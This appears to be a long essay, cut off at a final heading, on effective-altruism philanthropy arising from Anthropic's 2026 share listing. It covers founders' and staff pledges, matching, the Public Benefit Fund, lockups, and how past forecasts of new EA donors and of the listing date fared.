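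Suppose an early engineer pledges 10,000 shares and the company adds 30,000. At $83 a share, the charities the engineer chooses can expect $3.3 million, of which $830,000 comes from the engineer. A colleague who joined last year and pledges the same number of shares directs $1.7 million. The match gives early staff a lot of influence, because each of them decides where four times their own gift will go.

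The news site TechCrunch estimated that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the company will owe about $53 billion in matching shares, Canelakes reports. Both figures assume a share price of $95. The match is about 2.3 times the pledges, so roughly two thirds of the pledged stock must belong to people who qualify for the three-for-one rate.

The company pays its match in new non-voting shares, which uses no cash but leaves every other shareholder with a slightly smaller part of the company. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes a large non-cash expense for giving in the figures that Anthropic showed prospective investors. Buyers at the listing therefore knew or could have known about the cost, and still paid $83.

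### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced a third source of giving in October, a month before it listed. It committed 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth $70 billion at the listing price.

The fund is a limited liability company, not a charity, and Anthropic owns it outright, according to the company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). This form lets the fund give in different ways. It might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and Anthropic gives the harm AI could do to workers as an example of a problem to work on. Anthropic rules out using the shares for lobbying or political gifts. Because it owns the fund, Anthropic has not parted with the shares in the way that Dario Amodei has parted with his 4.6 million. The company has promised more detail on how the fund will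 run and has set no timetable for payments.

The board may also add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50% that the company's value rises above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, which would make the first addition possible at $124.50 a share. On 3 December the stock came within $1.32 of that. The board wouldn't have to add shares at that price, but a 2% addition would be worth around $45 billion, more than twenty times what effective altruism's donors gave in 2025.

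### What the share price does to the totals

All of these promises are in shares, so their dollar value changes with the share price. The table multiplies the number of shares in each channel by three prices from the first two weeks of trading. The numbers of staff and matching shares are TechCrunch's estimates divided by the $95 share price it assumed. Values are in billions of dollars, each rounded separately.

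| Channel | Shares (millions) | November low, $73.85 | Listing, $83 | 3 December, $118.86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1,348 | 100 | 112 | 160 |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 | 63 | 70 | 101 |
| Company match | 558 | 41 | 46 | 66 |
| Staff pledges | 242 | 18 | 20 | 29 |
| Total | 2,995 | 221 | 249 | 356 |

The total rose by $135 billion between the November low and 3 December, though no donor had promised anything more. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $3 billion. Newspapers' estimates disagree mostly because they use different share prices. TechCrunch's widely repeated figure of $156 billion leaves out the founders and assumes $95 a share. Four days later, the same shares were worth $144 billion.

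Even the lowest column assumes that donors could sell at the quoted price, but they could not sell everything at once. The table covers three billion shares, more than two and a half times as many as Anthropic sold in its listing. Alameda had a worse version of this problem with its holding of FTX's token, FTT. Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day, so the price is based on far more buying and selling than FTT's ever was. But if the founders, the fund and the staff all sold within a few months, they would probably get less than the table suggests.

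### When the shares can move

Few of these shares can be sold yet. Most holders face a lockup of up to 180 days from 18 November, ending in mid-May 2027, or earlier if the company reports its first-quarter results before then. The founders have the longest lockup, up to a year, although some of their shares are released after around 180 days.

The lockup ends in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the calendar from the prospectus:

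- On the first day of trading, staff, former staff and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares.
- Investors and staff can sell up to 303 million more on 15 December and as many again on 5 January.
- Another 353 million come free on 19 January, and the same number on 2 February.
- About 1.7 billion follow just after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026.

After that, more batches of shares become available to sell following each set of results. Michael Kramer, the investor who wrote the article, expects so many additional shares to put downward pressure on the price. The stock has risen by about a third since he wrote on 20 November, but none of the later batches had become available by then.

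The first-day allowance explains why some press reports describe staff as free to sell at once and others describe them as waiting until spring. At $83 each, the 315 million shares were worth $26 billion, so some employees could have raised a lot of money immediately. The number who did isn't public.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest single holding meant for charity may be at OpenAI rather than Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about 26% of the company after its October 2025 restructuring, a stake then worth around $130 billion. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 26% would be worth about $220 billion. But OpenAI has sold new shares since the restructuring, which reduces every earlier holder's percentage, so a range of $180–220 billion is safer. That range also depends on a price that investors agreed in a single funding round, not one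 set by daily trading.

A nonprofit already owns these shares, so no individual has to keep a promise, as the Anthropic founders must with their $112 billion. It is uncertain how fast the foundation will sell the shares and what it will spend the money on. It has announced a first commitment of $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against risks from AI, but has not said by when it will spend it.

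### Ransohoff's estimate of yearly giving

Charities plan by the year, so a total in the hundreds of billions is of little use to them. Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, tried to work out a yearly figure in a May 2026 blog post. Ransohoff considered money from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees. Pollard reports the result as at least $37 billion a year in additional intended giving. The post came out five months before Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund.

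The estimate of intended giving uses the companies' valuations at the time and assumes that people will give what they have said they will, although few technology executives have yet given away most of a fortune. It also assumes that they will give quickly. At May's share price of $58.90, adjusted for a later split, the founders' pledge, the staff pledges and the match came to about $125 billion. Adding some $190 billion for the OpenAI Foundation gives around $315 billion. The owners would have to give away about 12% of that each year to reach $37 billion. American law requires private foundations to pay out only about 5%, which would yield $16 billion.

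The rise in the share price since May has made the estimate easier to meet. At the price of 3 December, the same holdings were worth about $450 billion, and $37 billion would be 8% of that. So Ransohoff's figure isn't extravagant if the shares hold their value and the donors give faster than most foundations. Pollard quotes several people who expect the donors to do so, including Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy. Soskis thinks the sense of danger and promise around AI should push them to act more urgently than earlier generations of the very rich.

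Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so $37 billion would add about 6%. The causes that effective altruists favour received about $2 billion that year, so even a tenth of Ransohoff's sum would nearly triple their funding.

It is less clear whether nonprofits could use that much money. Ransohoff used a round figure of $50 billion a year to illustrate the scale. That could fund a hundred organisations the size of GiveWell, but only one GiveWell exists. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard" and not automatic.

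### What charities had received by early December

The traceable payments are small. In November Anthropic promised $50 million through 2027 to a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation, for Bay Area nonprofits. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and GLIDE, a charity that helps poor people in San Francisco. A company spokesperson said this money is separate from the Public Benefit Fund.

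The company has also made two larger pledges related to employment. It promised $200 million to study and soften AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places people early in their careers at nonprofits to help those organizations use AI. Most of that money is still only pledged, and some of it will pay for work that also brings new users to AI products. The $40 million the company gave this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, is political spending and should be counted separately.

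The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says at least one of the founders will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. That would be a real gift, but it would not fund a working charity.

Employees have probably given more than these sums suggest, since some of them had cash from the February sale. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, a company that runs donor-advised funds and works with Anthropic, says that people in AI "are giving now". But Nash's business depends on such accounts, and a deposit in one isn't yet a payment to anybody. It would be unfair to read much into the small amounts two weeks after a listing, while most of the shares are still under lockup. Charities would still be unwise to budget for any of the larger sums next year.

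Some charities are preparing anyway. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, a small nonprofit that funds research on wild animal welfare, has met a couple of Anthropic employees and expects substantial new support for animal causes. Shorb says effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

GiveDirectly has gone further, raising investment this year to build up a supply of phones before the donations arrive so that it can grow quickly. It sends cash to poor households by mobile phone and supplies the phones for about $15 each, usually deducting the cost from the first payment. Its chief executive, Nick Allardice, told Pollard he was cautiously optimistic and added, "I can't foresee the future".

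## What forecasters said about new donors, and how they did

Members of the effective altruism movement have made numerical forecasts about its future funding since at least 2021. They estimated how many more billionaires the movement would have, whether it would gain another donor as large as Moskovitz and Tuna and, later, when Anthropic would go public. Most of these forecasts included dates. The forecasts about Anthropic going public are easy to score, but those about donors are harder because they depend on who counts as an effective altruist, and Anthropic's founders are difficult to classify.

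### Another donor as large as Good Ventures

The Metaculus question *Will there be another donor on the scale of 2020 Good Ventures* opened on 30 June 2021 and asks whether the effective altruism movement will have another donor in 2026 as large as Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation was in 2020. According to *An analysis of Metaculus predictions of future EA resources*, only 24 people had answered it some weeks later, and 17 had answered a companion question on whether Bankman-Fried would give away $1 billion before 2031.

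In early 2025, the combined forecast of 76 people was 40%. Bankman-Fried had been the obvious candidate in 2021, but by early 2025 he was in prison, so the forecasters presumably had someone else in mind.

Forecasting closed on 31 May 2026, and the answer is due on 1 January 2027. If "scale" means wealth, the answer looks like yes. MacAskill estimated the money behind Open Philanthropy at $14 billion in 2020, and each of Anthropic's seven founders held about $20 billion of stock on the day it listed. If it means money given, the comparison is close, because Dario Amodei's gift to donor-advised funds was worth nearly as much at the listing price as all of Open Philanthropy's grants in 2021. But those funds may not pay anything to the movement's favourite causes in 2026, or ever. A forecast of 40% would look reasonable either way.

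### MacAskill's fluke and Patel's bet

In 2022, while FTX was still growing, MacAskill asked whether the movement's large donors were flukes. He had wondered this about Moskovitz and Tuna, but changed his mind after FTX produced a second fortune. He wrote that FTX's growth was unusual, but it did not seem to him "a several-orders-of-magnitude sort of fluke". He also listed other possible donors: Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, at least one billionaire outside FTX who was earning to give, and around ten signers of the Giving Pledge with some sympathy for the movement's ideas. He warned that total funding could fall a lot within five years if FTX crashed, but on average he expected it to grow.

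MacAskill gave no probability or deadline for a new donor, so it is hard to say what would have proved him wrong. He was right in a loose sense, since a far larger fortune with ties to the movement has appeared within five years. But his evidence was bad, because Bankman-Fried's $24 billion depended on a company that was spending its customers' deposits. Without that money, the movement's record in 2022 was one very large fortune, from Facebook, which its owner had made before the movement existed.

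Dwarkesh Patel, whose trust in Bankman-Fried's sincerity turned out to be half justified, was more specific. He backed his prediction of many more effective altruist billionaires with a $250 bet, at even odds, that there would be at least ten new ones within five years. Besides the loyalty of idealistic staff, he had two reasons. One was that ambitious people want glory, and making a fortune to give it away is a glorious project. The other was that people who plan to give their money away have less reason to turn down gambles that could make them very rich. Most people turn such gambles down because a second $10 million adds much less to their comfort than the first, but it buys about as many malaria nets.

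A reader illustrated the argument about risk with someone who has $500 million and can take a gamble with a 1% chance of $60 billion and a 99% chance of nothing. The average result is $600 million, so a committed altruist might accept where almost anyone else would refuse. We would then expect more billionaires among effective altruists than among similar people, but also 99 bankruptcies for each billionaire, which Patel did not count.

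In August 2022, traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, gave Patel's ten billionaires a 38% chance. Traders in another Manifold market gave a 79% chance that by 2031 there would be at least one new effective altruist billionaire whose money came from neither cryptocurrency nor inheritance. These probabilities are hard to reconcile unless the traders expected nearly all the new money to come from crypto.

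### Grunewald's model

Erich Grunewald, a member of the movement, thought Patel's odds were too generous and built a model to check them in *How many EA billionaires five years from now* (2022). The model takes three inputs, and for each he gave a range that he was 90% sure contained the true value.

He first estimated the number of committed effective altruists at about 9,500, with a range of 6,500 to 14,000. Rethink Priorities had estimated 6,500 in 2019, and three years of 14% annual growth bring that to roughly 9,600.

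Next he estimated the chance that a member is a billionaire. He counted five billionaires in the movement. They were Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried, Gary Wang of FTX and one person he could not name. Five out of 9,500 is 0.0526%, or one in 1,900. Because five is a small sample, he also looked at a larger comparable group, Ivy League graduates. He found 231 billionaires among an estimated 1.3 million living graduates, which is 0.0177%, or about one in 5,650. The graduate total is rough because he had a figure only for Yale and estimated the others from their current student numbers. He used the two rates as the ends of his range, with a midpoint of about 0.031%.

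The last input was growth in membership, between −5% and +40% a year, with a midpoint of 17.5%.

At the midpoints of the ranges, 17.5% annual growth would take membership from 9,500 to about 21,300 in five years, a gain of 11,800. Multiplying that gain by 0.031% gives 3.7 more billionaires. Grunewald's software sampled repeatedly from the full ranges and produced a median of 3.5. It gave a 76% chance of at least one more billionaire, a 37% chance of at least five, and a 14% chance of ten or more. Patel's bet implied a 50% chance of ten or more. When Grunewald dropped the Ivy League rate and used only the movement's own record, the chance of ten or more rose to 31%. To get above 50%, he also had to assume that membership would grow by 25% a year.

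His numbers were more optimistic than those of Nuño Sempere, a forecaster whose draft model of the movement's future wealth included an "optimistic" 18% chance of a new billionaire each year. At that rate, the chance of at least one new billionaire in five years is 63%, and the average number is about one.

Readers found several problems with Grunewald's model. Of his five billionaires, only Bankman-Fried and Wang had been effective altruists before they were rich, so his rate counts both members who made fortunes and rich people who joined. Grunewald knew this, and guessed that at least a third of any ten new billionaires would have joined after making their money. Readers also pointed out that Ivy League billionaires are 63 years old on average, while effective altruists are mostly young. They added that somebody who joins in 2023 has little time to build a billion-dollar company by 2027.

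The reader could have taken that last objection further. Grunewald assumed that new billionaires would come only from growth in membership and that the 9,500 people already in the movement would produce no more, but the new fortunes came from that existing group. Dario Amodei, an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge, was among the 9,500 if he counts as a member at all. The movement also stopped growing soon after Grunewald published. With growth of 5% a year, his method gives less than one new billionaire by 2027.

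### After FTX

Grunewald had forecast the net change in the number of effective altruist billionaires, which fell to minus two within three months when Bankman-Fried and Wang lost their fortunes. In February 2023 he wrote that reaching his original forecast of 3.5 would now take 5.5 new billionaires, which seemed improbable. He instead guessed a net gain of about 2 between then and mid-2027 (with a range from −1 to 7), which would return the movement to its August 2022 number. He lowered his forecast because he thought less of effective altruists' ability to make money, expected slower growth, and thought wealthy donors were now more likely to stay anonymous or dissociate themselves from the movement.

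He was right about growth for the next two years but, so far, very wrong about making money. The best forecast in the piece was the remark about donors who dissociate themselves, as Anthropic's leaders have since done.

The model had also won a prize in a contest for Squiggle, a programming language for rough estimates. A judge later pointed out that the model's estimate of the chance of the movement losing a billionaire was 5–10%. That was partly luck, because the total in Grunewald's code can fall only if membership shrinks, and the code doesn't model a company going bankrupt. Still, anyone who had taken the possibility seriously might have budgeted more carefully. According to *Winners of the Squiggle Experimentation and 80,000 Hours*, people seem to have read the forecast on the forum and then forgotten it.

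Grunewald later said that he should have allowed for fortunes rising and falling together, above all the two at FTX. Fortunes also rose together at Anthropic, which produced seven billionaires. Suppose billionaires come in groups of seven and there is an even chance of one such group in five years. The expected number is 3.5, but the result will be either seven or zero, so a charity that plans for three or four will be wrong either way.

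### Seven, two or none

Any score for Patel or Grunewald depends on whether Anthropic's founders are effective altruists, and people had proposed quite different tests. One market that Grunewald cited counted only billionaires "who identify as effective altruists". Another accepted anyone who said so in public, had signed the Giving What We Can pledge, or reported high engagement in the movement's own survey. The strictest terms came from somebody who offered Patel odds of four to one against ten new billionaires. Each would have to appear as a billionaire in Forbes or Bloomberg, owe nothing to FTX or Moskovitz, and give more than $50 million to the movement's causes in 2027 alone. (Patel eventually accepted, for $10 against $40, and the other party decided that was too little to bother with.)

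The table applies three tests to Anthropic's seven founders. The last column subtracts the two FTX fortunes and ignores everyone else.

| Test | Founders who pass | Net change since August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls themselves an effective altruist | probably none | −2 |
| Has signed the Giving What We Can pledge | at least 2 | 0 or more |
| Has promised most of a fortune to charity and works among people with ties to the movement | 7 | +5 |

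Grunewald's original forecast of 3.5 is too high by the strictest test and too low by the loosest. His revised range, −1 to 7 new billionaires from February 2023, contains all three results, but it is so wide that it predicted little. The count is below the ten Patel needs in every row. He could still win by mid-2027 if enough early employees are billionaires and his opponent agrees to count them.

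The Giving What We Can test gives odd results for people who have left. Somebody who signed at 25 and now rejects the label would pass, while a founder who never signed but gives away 80% of a fortune would fail. A story from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes it even harder to say who belongs to the movement. Pollard reports that Kaplan and Dario Amodei, then doctoral students, shared a car to a fellowship event. Whatever they called themselves, they spent the ride discussing the movement's central question of how to investigate thoroughly which charitable causes could do the most good.

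Most people who estimate how many of Anthropic's newly rich are effective altruists have a stake in the answer. Outside critics define the group broadly. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, divides the newly rich into open effective altruists, those "hiding in plain sight" and those who are merely curious, and objects to all three groups. The headline of Stock (2026), *Effective Altruism's big payday*, also credits the money to the movement. Anthropic's leaders, who have a business to protect, define the group narrowly, while charities hoping for grants have a reason to define it broadly.

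The starting figure in 2022 had the same problem. One reader thought Grunewald's five had left out Jed McCaleb, who founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple, and another would have added Vitalik Buterin, who created Ethereum. Others in crypto had written favorably about the movement without joining it. Someone reran the model with more billionaires at the start. Starting with seven raised the chance of ten more from 14% to 18%, and starting with fifteen raised it to 32%. Leaving out the Ivy League rate as well raised it to 67%. So the forecast for Patel's bet could move from unlikely to likely depending on who was counted and whether the model used that rate.

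Where the money goes matters more for planning than what the donors call themselves. The four-to-one terms come closest to measuring this because they cover gifts to particular causes in a particular year. Nobody can score the founders on those terms until the end of 2027.

### When Anthropic would list

A listing either happens or doesn't, so these forecasts can be graded with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no. A perfect forecast scores 0, a certain but wrong one scores 1, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

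| Forecast about Anthropic | Made in | Chance given | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a planned listing before October 2024 | 2024 | 25% | no | 0.06 |
| Announces a planned listing before July 2025 | May 2025 | 15% | no | 0.02 |
| Lists by the end of 2028 | December 2025 | 30% | yes | 0.49 |
| Lists before 2030 | February 2026 | 81% | yes | 0.04 |
| Lists by 31 October 2026 | August 2026 | 72% | no | 0.52 |
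| Lists by 31 December 2026 | August 2026 | 82% | yes | 0.03 |

The two earliest forecasts come from Metaculus, one from a question on its *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* page and the other from *Before July 1, 2025, will Anthropic announce that it is planning an* (2025). Both scored well, but "probably not" is an easy answer when the deadline is short.

The 30% comes from a reader of Jeff Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, posted in December 2025. The reader gave a 20% chance of a listing in 2029 or later and 50% for never, because Anthropic might fail as ordinary businesses do, build human-level AI first, or not list before humans went extinct. Another reader was about 95% sure that AI was in a bubble. These views were more reasonable than the score suggests. According to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*, Anthropic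 was still making a loss by standard accounting when it listed, had $6.2 billion of debt, and had committed to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years. The mistake was to treat survival as a condition for listing, since companies that need a great deal of money often list to raise it.

Kaufman relied on Manifold, where the median listing date was then June 2027, seven months too late. He cared about the date because it affected when to give. For example, if other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give, splitting it evenly would bring this year's budget to $1.1 million. Giving it all this year would raise that budget by another 9% and reduce next year's by only about 1%. A reader pointed out that staff might be able to sell shares without a listing, as OpenAI's staff recently had. Anthropic's staff did so in February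 2026.

By that month the median date in Manifold's *At what valuation will Anthropic IPO?* was 12 March 2027, still nearly four months late. In April, when Manifold's traders put the chance of a listing within a year at about 75%, an Anthropic employee warned members that only the inner circle of the company's finance team could know, and advised them not to change careers on that basis.

Anthropic confidentially sent the regulator a draft of its listing documents on 1 June, and reports pointed to an October listing, according to FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic complete its IPO* (2026). The August figures in the table are prices from Polymarket, where people bet real money on future events, as reproduced in Orrery's *Anthropic IPO by __?*. Traders took the reported target nearly at face value and missed by 19 days. Kaufman's pessimistic reader had said in December that things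 people want to do by a certain date will probably happen later. That was a better guide to October than the market was, though the same reader's long-range forecast was the worst in the table.

Once Anthropic filed publicly, forecasters could estimate its pricing date mostly by counting days from the filing. FutureSearch's *Anthropic IPO pricing date* (2026) found a median of 27.5 days between public filing and pricing across 22 large American listings since 2019, and gave 18 or 19 November as the earliest realistic date. On 14 November the Metaculus estimate was 21 November. Anthropic set its price on the 18th and began trading the next day. These late forecasts were very accurate but of almost no use to a charity, which needs to know a year ahead.

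Traders also bet on Anthropic's value at listing. In February 2026 they gave about a 50% chance to less than $800 billion, 28% to $0.8–1.3 trillion, and 16% to $1.3–2.1 trillion. The market's rule refers to market capitalisation, which was about $1.1 trillion at listing, in the 28% bracket. The reported $1.5 trillion is the fully diluted value, which falls in the 16% bracket. The traders' forecast therefore looks better by market capitalisation than by fully diluted value.

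### How much they would give

Forecasts of giving vary more than forecasts of the listing ever did. In May 2026, traders in Manifold's *By the end of 2030, how much Anthropic money will have been* gave a 6% chance that nobody would donate anything from Anthropic shares by then, 32% to a total under $1 billion, and 13% to more than $30 billion. Their median forecast was a little over $3 billion, about 2% of what the founders, the staff and the company (through its match) had promised, valued at that month's share price. The market was small, and Dario Amodei's gift to a donor-advised fund already rules out zero if such gifts count as charity.

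Nan Ransohoff's estimate from the same month starts from roughly $370 billion of assets and runs from $37 billion to $100 billion a year, according to *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026). The estimate includes the OpenAI Foundation, which the Manifold question leaves out, but that cannot explain a gap this wide. Ransohoff assumed that donors would give what they promised, while the traders seem to have assumed that most would not, or not by 2030. Chuzeville's own model, from July, is between the two. It reduces the assets in stages to account for shares that people cannot yet sell, slow payment, and donors who prefer other causes.

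### Where the forecasters were looking

None of the forecasts from 2021 and 2022 named an AI company as the likely source of new donors. The Metaculus question left the source open. MacAskill listed Skype, earning to give and unnamed entrepreneurs. Patel's leading example was FTX. Nearly all the readers who thought Grunewald's model was too low pointed to cryptocurrency, and one recalled a calculation that half of the world's new billionaires would be crypto investors if bitcoin reached $200,000.

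They were looking at the source of the last fortune. But FTX had invested in Anthropic that spring, a few months before Patel made his bet. By the time Kaufman wrote about Anthropic's employees in December 2025, people were discussing a $300 billion valuation for the company, and naming it as a source of new wealth no longer took much foresight.

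## Whether large fortunes should have been expected before advanced AI

The forecasters of 2021 and 2022 mostly looked for new donors in cryptocurrency, but an argument that pointed to AI companies was already available to them. It has four premises:

- AI companies would become very valuable before AI changed the economy beyond recognition.
- People with altruistic commitments would own a sizeable share of those companies.
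- They could sell their shares in time.
- They would give the money away in time for it to matter.

The money arrives only if all four conditions hold. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the combined chance would be 24%. The actual figure would be somewhat higher, because a company whose value rises sharply can more easily let its staff sell shares. A chance of that size is enough to include the money in a plan but not enough to justify hiring anyone. By mid-2022 there were good reasons to expect valuable companies with altruistic owners, but much weaker reasons to expect that those owners could sell soon and would give quickly.

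### What AI companies would be worth

People who expected advanced AI disagreed about whether AI companies would have time to get rich first. In February 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which the world's output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff because a mediocre version of a technology usually comes before an excellent one, and mediocre advanced AI would already be worth a fortune. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky is associated with the opposing view, that an AI system might improve itself from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within months or less. Anyone who believed that had good reason to expect no AI fortunes, because AI companies' shares would have no time to rise.

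On the slow view, shares in AI companies could rise very early, because investors pay for profits long before they arrive. If we leave aside interest and risk, investors who think a company has a one in ten chance of being worth $10 trillion some day might pay $1 trillion for it now.

Some people were already planning for huge profits. In March 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a charity, set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. Its first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and the nonprofit would keep the rest. OpenAI evidently thought a hundredfold return was possible, though so high a limit was also easy to promise.

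In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause. An AI company that adopted it would bind itself in advance to share its gains with the world if its profits grew so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. In their example, the share a company owed rose steeply once its annual profits passed 1% of the world's output, nearly $900 billion at the time. They thought such profits unlikely but worth preparing for while the promise would still cost companies little.

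Neither the Windfall Clause nor OpenAI's profit cap fits what happened. Anthropic's founders became billionaires while their company was still losing money, so it would have owed nothing under the clause. OpenAI dropped its cap in the restructuring of October 2025, when its nonprofit took ordinary shares instead.

In 2019 a sceptic who doubted that AI would produce large fortunes could have pointed to DeepMind, then the best-known AI laboratory. Google had bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, so most of the later gains went to Google's shareholders. If other laboratories had also sold early, their founders would have been rich, but not rich enough to fund a whole movement.

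Other sceptics thought AI would disappoint. As late as December 2025, one member of the effective altruism movement argued that AI was a bubble and that its collapse would be far larger than that of FTX. They cited a survey in which 76% of AI experts doubted that scaling up current methods would produce human-level AI. A reader replied that AI companies could be valuable without human-level AI if their models made office workers much more productive. Anthropic's revenue in 2026 supports the reader's argument.

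A careful observer in 2022 could have taken seriously the possibility that an AI company would reach $100 billion, though nobody could have known that one would be worth more than a trillion dollars within four years. If the founders held a tenth of a $100 billion company, they would have $10 billion between them, not far below the $14 billion that MacAskill had estimated was behind Open Philanthropy in 2020.

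### Who would own the shares

Altruists could get a stake in AI companies by buying shares or by working there. One argument for buying shares is mission hedging, which means investing so as to have more money in scenarios where it does more good. Hillebrandt presented the idea in a short talk in 2017, then developed it from work by the economist Brigitte Roth Tran in *A generalized strategy of ‘mission hedging’* (2018).

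Hillebrandt gives the example of a climate foundation with $1 million to invest. A diversified portfolio earns $50,000 whatever happens to the climate. Fossil fuel shares earn $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Hillebrandt assumes that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe, because there is more harm to prevent. On average, the fossil fuel shares earn 30% less than the diversified portfolio but buy 11% more healthy life (3,050 years compared with 2,750).

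By the same reasoning, someone worried about AI should own shares in the companies that build it. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise just as safety work becomes urgent. If AI stalls, the investor loses money, but the money is less needed.

Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for charity, tested this in 2022 and came away doubtful. Dickens compared a basket of AI companies with an equally risky diversified portfolio, bought partly with borrowed money, and asked which was the better investment for a donor's next dollar. The answer depends heavily on how closely AI shares track AI progress. Dickens found only weak correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means moving in perfect step. Across dozens of industries over 40 years, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share returns was 0.21, and it fell to 0.04 once Dickens removed the movements of the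 whole market. Semiconductor shares had a correlation of 0.17 with scores on AI tests, barely higher than the 0.15 for the American stock market as a whole.

The diversified portfolio was the better choice under most assumptions. Dickens points out that a baker with a 10% profit margin needs a hedge, because a 5% rise in the price of wheat wipes out about half the profit. A 5% change in AI progress, by contrast, does not make a donor's money much more useful.

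Dickens asked only whether AI shares make a good hedge, and noted that they would look better if they also beat the market. Anthropic's early owners did so well because their shares beat the market. The company's value rose more than 250-fold between the spring of 2023 and the listing, though new shares diluted each owner's gain. Anyone who thought in 2021 that the world was underestimating AI had a reason to buy apart from hedging.

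However, buying shares in large listed companies would never have given altruists a large stake in any company. To get one, they had to found a company, join it early or fund it at the start, and Hillebrandt warned against funding harmful companies at that stage. When an investor sells shares in a large listed company, someone else buys them and little changes. A start-up may have no other backer, so the investor's money could cause the harm it was supposed to hedge against.

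Jaan Tallinn took that risk. He had invested early in DeepMind, and in May 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in which Moskovitz also took part. People often ask Tallinn why he invests in a technology he fears. He answers that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so his refusal would not have stopped them. His investment is also a form of mission hedging, because he gives away more when he is richer and expects his giving to matter more if AI advances faster.

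His critics doubt that claim. One of them argued that Anthropic gained early support from having backers known to care about safety, and that the movement should have refused to help start another AI company. Tallinn concedes that such backers may have helped with early hiring. He also accepts that the objection has some force if investing is a policy that many like-minded people follow together. The computer scientist Wei Dai declined a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signalling approval of its plans. Tallinn is probably right that venture capital would have replaced his money, since several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff raised plenty of it, but it is harder to say whether it would have replaced his endorsement.

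Before 2021 there was little sign that altruists would own much of the AI industry. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 gave Karnofsky a board seat but no shares, because OpenAI had none to sell. The evidence was much stronger after Anthropic's first funding round. Its chief executive had been one of the first people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, Tallinn and Moskovitz owned part of the company, and FTX had since bought a stake. By then, an observer could have expected large fortunes from public information and a guess at what the company might be worth.

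### Getting the money out

Dickens argued that Anthropic shares probably could not be sold in time, in *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a discussion thread on the Effective Altruism Forum that evidently predates Anthropic's staff share sale of February 2026. Dickens thought it "pretty unlikely that Anthropic goes public at a time that matters", because advanced AI might first kill everyone or change the economy so much that a stock market listing no longer meant anything. Alternatively, AI progress might fizzle, and Anthropic would shrink or close because it could not grow as its investors expected.

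This claim is about which happens first, a listing or one of Dickens's three outcomes that would make a listing impossible. The chance that the listing comes first is roughly its yearly chance divided by the sum of the two yearly chances. If both are 15%, the listing comes first about half the time. Dickens gave no number, but if "pretty unlikely" means one in five, the three outcomes together had to be four times as likely each year as a listing. With a 15% yearly chance of a listing, they would need a 60% yearly chance, and Anthropic would probably not have lasted another year in a recognisable form.

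But a listing "at a time that matters" is less likely, because the owners must also have time to get through the lockup and choose their grants. If that takes a year and both chances are 15%, the probability drops from 50% to about 43%. It was therefore reasonable to doubt that the money would come in time, but Dickens's wording was too strong unless disaster or failure was very close.

Dickens thought a company-organised share sale was more likely than a listing, but that it would raise much less for charity. The company would limit how much each person could sell. Founders and executives, who own the most, would sell little, because selling would make them look less confident. Sellers would also donate only part of the proceeds. Dickens would have been surprised if a sale produced more than $1 billion for the movement's causes.

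The February 2026 sale went much as Dickens had described. According to one member, staff sold about $5 billion of shares, with a limit of $10 million each before tax, and their donor-advised funds sold another $250 million. To bring the total above $1 billion, staff would have had to give away 15% of their proceeds, all of it to the movement's causes.

Dickens was wrong about whether Anthropic would list before any of the three outcomes, but he may still be right about whether shareholders can sell in time, because most of the shares are still under lockup. Tallinn has the same difficulty. He says that his shares are hard to sell, which limits his giving, and that his policy of investing in start-ups and giving away the gains "does not work too well" if advanced AI comes very soon.

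In 2022, the weakest part of the argument for expecting new donors was the assumption that large fortunes would come before advanced AI. Someone who expected advanced AI within five years had reason to think that Anthropic would become valuable, but also to fear that its owners would not have time to sell their shares. Someone who expected it in thirty years had less reason to worry about timing, but also less reason to expect a great fortune soon. Large fortunes are most likely to come first if advanced AI is near enough to excite investors but a few years further off than they think.

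### Giving it away soon enough

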